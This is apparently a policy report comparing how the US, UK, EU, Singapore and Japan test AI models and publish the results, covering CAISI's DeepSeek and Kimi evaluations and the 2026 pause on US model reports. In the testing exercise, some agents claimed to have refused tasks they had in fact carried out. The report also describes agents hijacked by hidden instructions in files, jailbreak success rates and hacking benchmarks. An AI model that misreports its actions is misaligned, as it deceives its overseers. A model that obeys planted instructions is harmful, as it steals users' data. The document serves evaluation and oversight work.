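The Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. The following month, Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Under its old name, the institute had published joint reports with AISI on two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It seems to have published no stand-alone report on an American model since.

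NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

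CAISI also found that, in simulations, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Those two percentages measure resistance to a well-known attack, which developers can train their models to refuse. They are a poor guide to how well the American models would resist a determined attacker. AISI's own attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had worked on nearly every harmful question within five tries.

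When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results, he said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may well be sound, but Lutnick presented them as an argument for American products, and the institute was following an instruction to examine what the government calls "adversary" AI.

In December 2025, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi solved 40.0% of the Cybench hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%, but narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, and 7% when it asked in English.

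CAISI described Kimi as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Its own scores are more favorable to Kimi than that description. The two models tied on Cybench, but on the other hacking benchmark Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%.

CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, is the most careful of the three. CAISI committed to nine benchmarks before it saw the results, included two held-out tests, and ran the models as agents with Inspect. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek reported scores roughly level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but developers can choose which scores to advertise.

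| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | From a public platform | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning) | Held out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 78% | 60% | 44% |

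Opus 4.6 was never more than five points ahead of DeepSeek on the public science, software and mathematics tests, but it led by 16 or 17 points on the held-out ones. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but a difference in difficulty would too. The best models now get nearly everything right on some of the public tests, so they have no room to pull ahead. DeepSeek also trailed by 14 points on the hacking test, whose challenges came from a public platform, so leakage is probably not the whole explanation.

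To combine the nine benchmarks into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treated each model as a pupil and each task as an exam question, then estimated an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The model's chance of solving the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converted the abilities to a point scale on which every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

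The eight-month gap depends on which tests are used and how much each one counts. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects. AISI's shorter estimate for the same model, four to seven months, covered only hacking, so both could be right.

CAISI's reports name American models and give their scores, but use them as a baseline for evaluating Chinese models. This is partly because CAISI can test open-weight models without any company's cooperation, and partly because the government asked for the comparison. Someone choosing between two American chatbots would learn a fair amount from CAISI about their mathematical ability but very little about their safeguards.

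### The pause of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The directive came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons. It was to apply while the administration implemented an executive order that Trump had signed the week before.

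The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy, since the NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does and detailed results could help attackers. But AISI published hacking scores for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that spring without revealing how to carry out an attack.

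Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the order for leaving the most important judgements to a secretive intelligence agency, which makes them hard to contest. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made a more commercial argument in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings helped American researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

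In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI staff would move to the White House to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office. The administration had also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though nearly all its published evaluations carry the old name.

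By 8 November the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics feared officials might alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being near the president could bring it more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

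Some work has continued despite the pause. In July, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of a Chinese model. In October, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. DualChem has 600 questions about work that could be either useful or dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even the questions they had recognised as risky. Scale is keeping the data private.

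On 24 November, NIST also published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help that a person gets from AI. The draft is open for comment until 22 February. The centre therefore still publishes its work on methods, and its partners still publish some work, but the centre no longer regularly publishes its own reports on models.

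The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the US Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

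The American protections for research seem to have been little help against the pause, which the public learned about only because someone told a newspaper. Those protections were written for scientists' papers, whereas CAISI issues its model reports in its own name, as official publications.

### Europe, Singapore and Japan

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike AISI, is a regulator. The AI Act allows the office to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. The Act also allows the Commission to fine these developers from August 2026.

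In return, Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps to apply the law, to protect the trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they obtain from companies. AISI can negotiate with a company over what to publish. The AI Office has a stronger right to obtain information than AISI does, but less freedom to publish it.

The EU's rules on officials' own writing are more generous than Britain's. Under the Staff Regulations, Commission staff must tell their employer before publishing anything about the EU's work. The employer then has 30 working days to object, and must be able to show that publication could seriously harm the EU's interests. If it does not answer in time, the official can go ahead. No such deadline applies when an AISI researcher seeks clearance before a conference.

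The AI Office's best-known publication is the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025, which independent experts drafted with the office's help. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to send the office a risk report for each of their most advanced models. The public does not automatically see these reports.

Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University and works closely with the government's media and technology regulator. In 2024, the regulator and its partners released Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing language models. Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body outside the ministries. In September 2024, the institute published a guide to red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Neither institute seems to have published its procedure for approving research, at least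 in English.

### Nine participants test AI agents together

Governments with different rules can still publish together, most easily about methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links institutes and government offices that test AI. In July 2025, AISI announced an exercise on testing agents run by nine of the network's participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States, which hosted the network's first meeting in 2024, is not among the nine.

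*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the exercise in which Britain led the work on hacking and Singapore led a study of fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For Singapore's study, the participants adapted 158 tasks from public datasets, half on fraud and half on leaks, and translated them from English into eight other languages, including Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud.

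Singapore then used Moonshot to run two models as agents. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data. A third group of tasks was harmless but easy to do carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and then people judged it as well.

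The participants said that the models' results were not their main interest, because agent testing was so new. They called the models A, B, C and D and described each only by its size, its languages and whether its weights were open. The practical lessons are mostly about what can go wrong in a test:

- Some existing datasets use a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so the same action can produce different results each time. The participants wrote fixed tools by hand to make the comparison between languages fair.
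- An agent can claim to have refused a task that it has in fact carried out. Judges therefore need to see every step it took as well as its final answer.
- An agent that refuses everything is safe but useless, so the participants marked the refusal of a harmless task as a failure.
- Translating a question is fairly simple, but translating a tool means deciding which parts of the code a programmer in that country would leave in English.

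The human annotators could consult the judging models' verdicts while making their own. This probably made the models look more reliable than they were, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Asking the annotators to decide first would have given a better measure of how often the models were wrong.

Focusing on method probably made the report easier to approve, because nine sets of officials did not have to agree on what to say about a company or worry about losing its cooperation. A business choosing an AI agent could use the report to learn how to test one, but could not find out from it which agents to avoid.

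### Two governments assess Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American institutes published an assessment that named a company's model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let people download it by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on the 23rd, a week after the release and about six weeks after the reported pause.

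The institutes used two main tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The other, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had used to test Claude Mythos Preview.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June) | Most capable US models |
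|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Not given in the text |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in the most serious kind of exploit | 0 of 41 | Not given in the text | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The assessment's main conclusion was that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models. A more worrying result was that Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. As with Mythos Preview, the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems.

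The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. They have no comparable finding for the closed American models, because they had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

They put "preliminary" in the title, explaining that Moonshot's model was awkward to host, so they had run only a selection of tests, and that their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. The AI Security Institute separately planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public.

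The Kimi K3 assessment differs from the institutes' earlier reports in ways that suggest how two governments agree on a text. In their 2024 reports, the institutes presented their results separately, which let them make different choices about biology. They wrote the Kimi K3 assessment as one author, and readers cannot tell which institute ran which test. They covered only hacking, which both had published on before, and left out political material like that in CAISI's DeepSeek report, which included a censorship test and a quotation from a minister. They also did not name the leading American models in the text, although CAISI had named its comparison models in May.

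It probably helped that the model was Chinese. Neither institute had to protect a relationship with Moonshot, Britain had no obvious reason to object to the conclusion, and the White House could welcome it. Agreeing on a text about a weakness in an American model would be much harder, and the two institutes have not published such a text since 2024.

### The institutes compared

| Institute | Who approves publication? | What do published tests name? | What code has it released? |
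|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Its department, through an unpublished procedure | Often the model, especially in hacking tests since 2026 | Inspect and related tools |
| US: CAISI, now CAISSI | NIST's reviewers for research papers; White House officials reportedly paused model reports | Chinese models, and usually the American models compared with them | A version of AgentDojo |
| EU: AI Office | The Commission, which has 30 working days to object to officials' own writing | No models named in the joint exercise; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
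| Singapore | Unknown | No models named in the joint exercise; otherwise unknown | Moonshot, through the government's technology regulator |
| Japan | Unknown | No models named in the joint exercise; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
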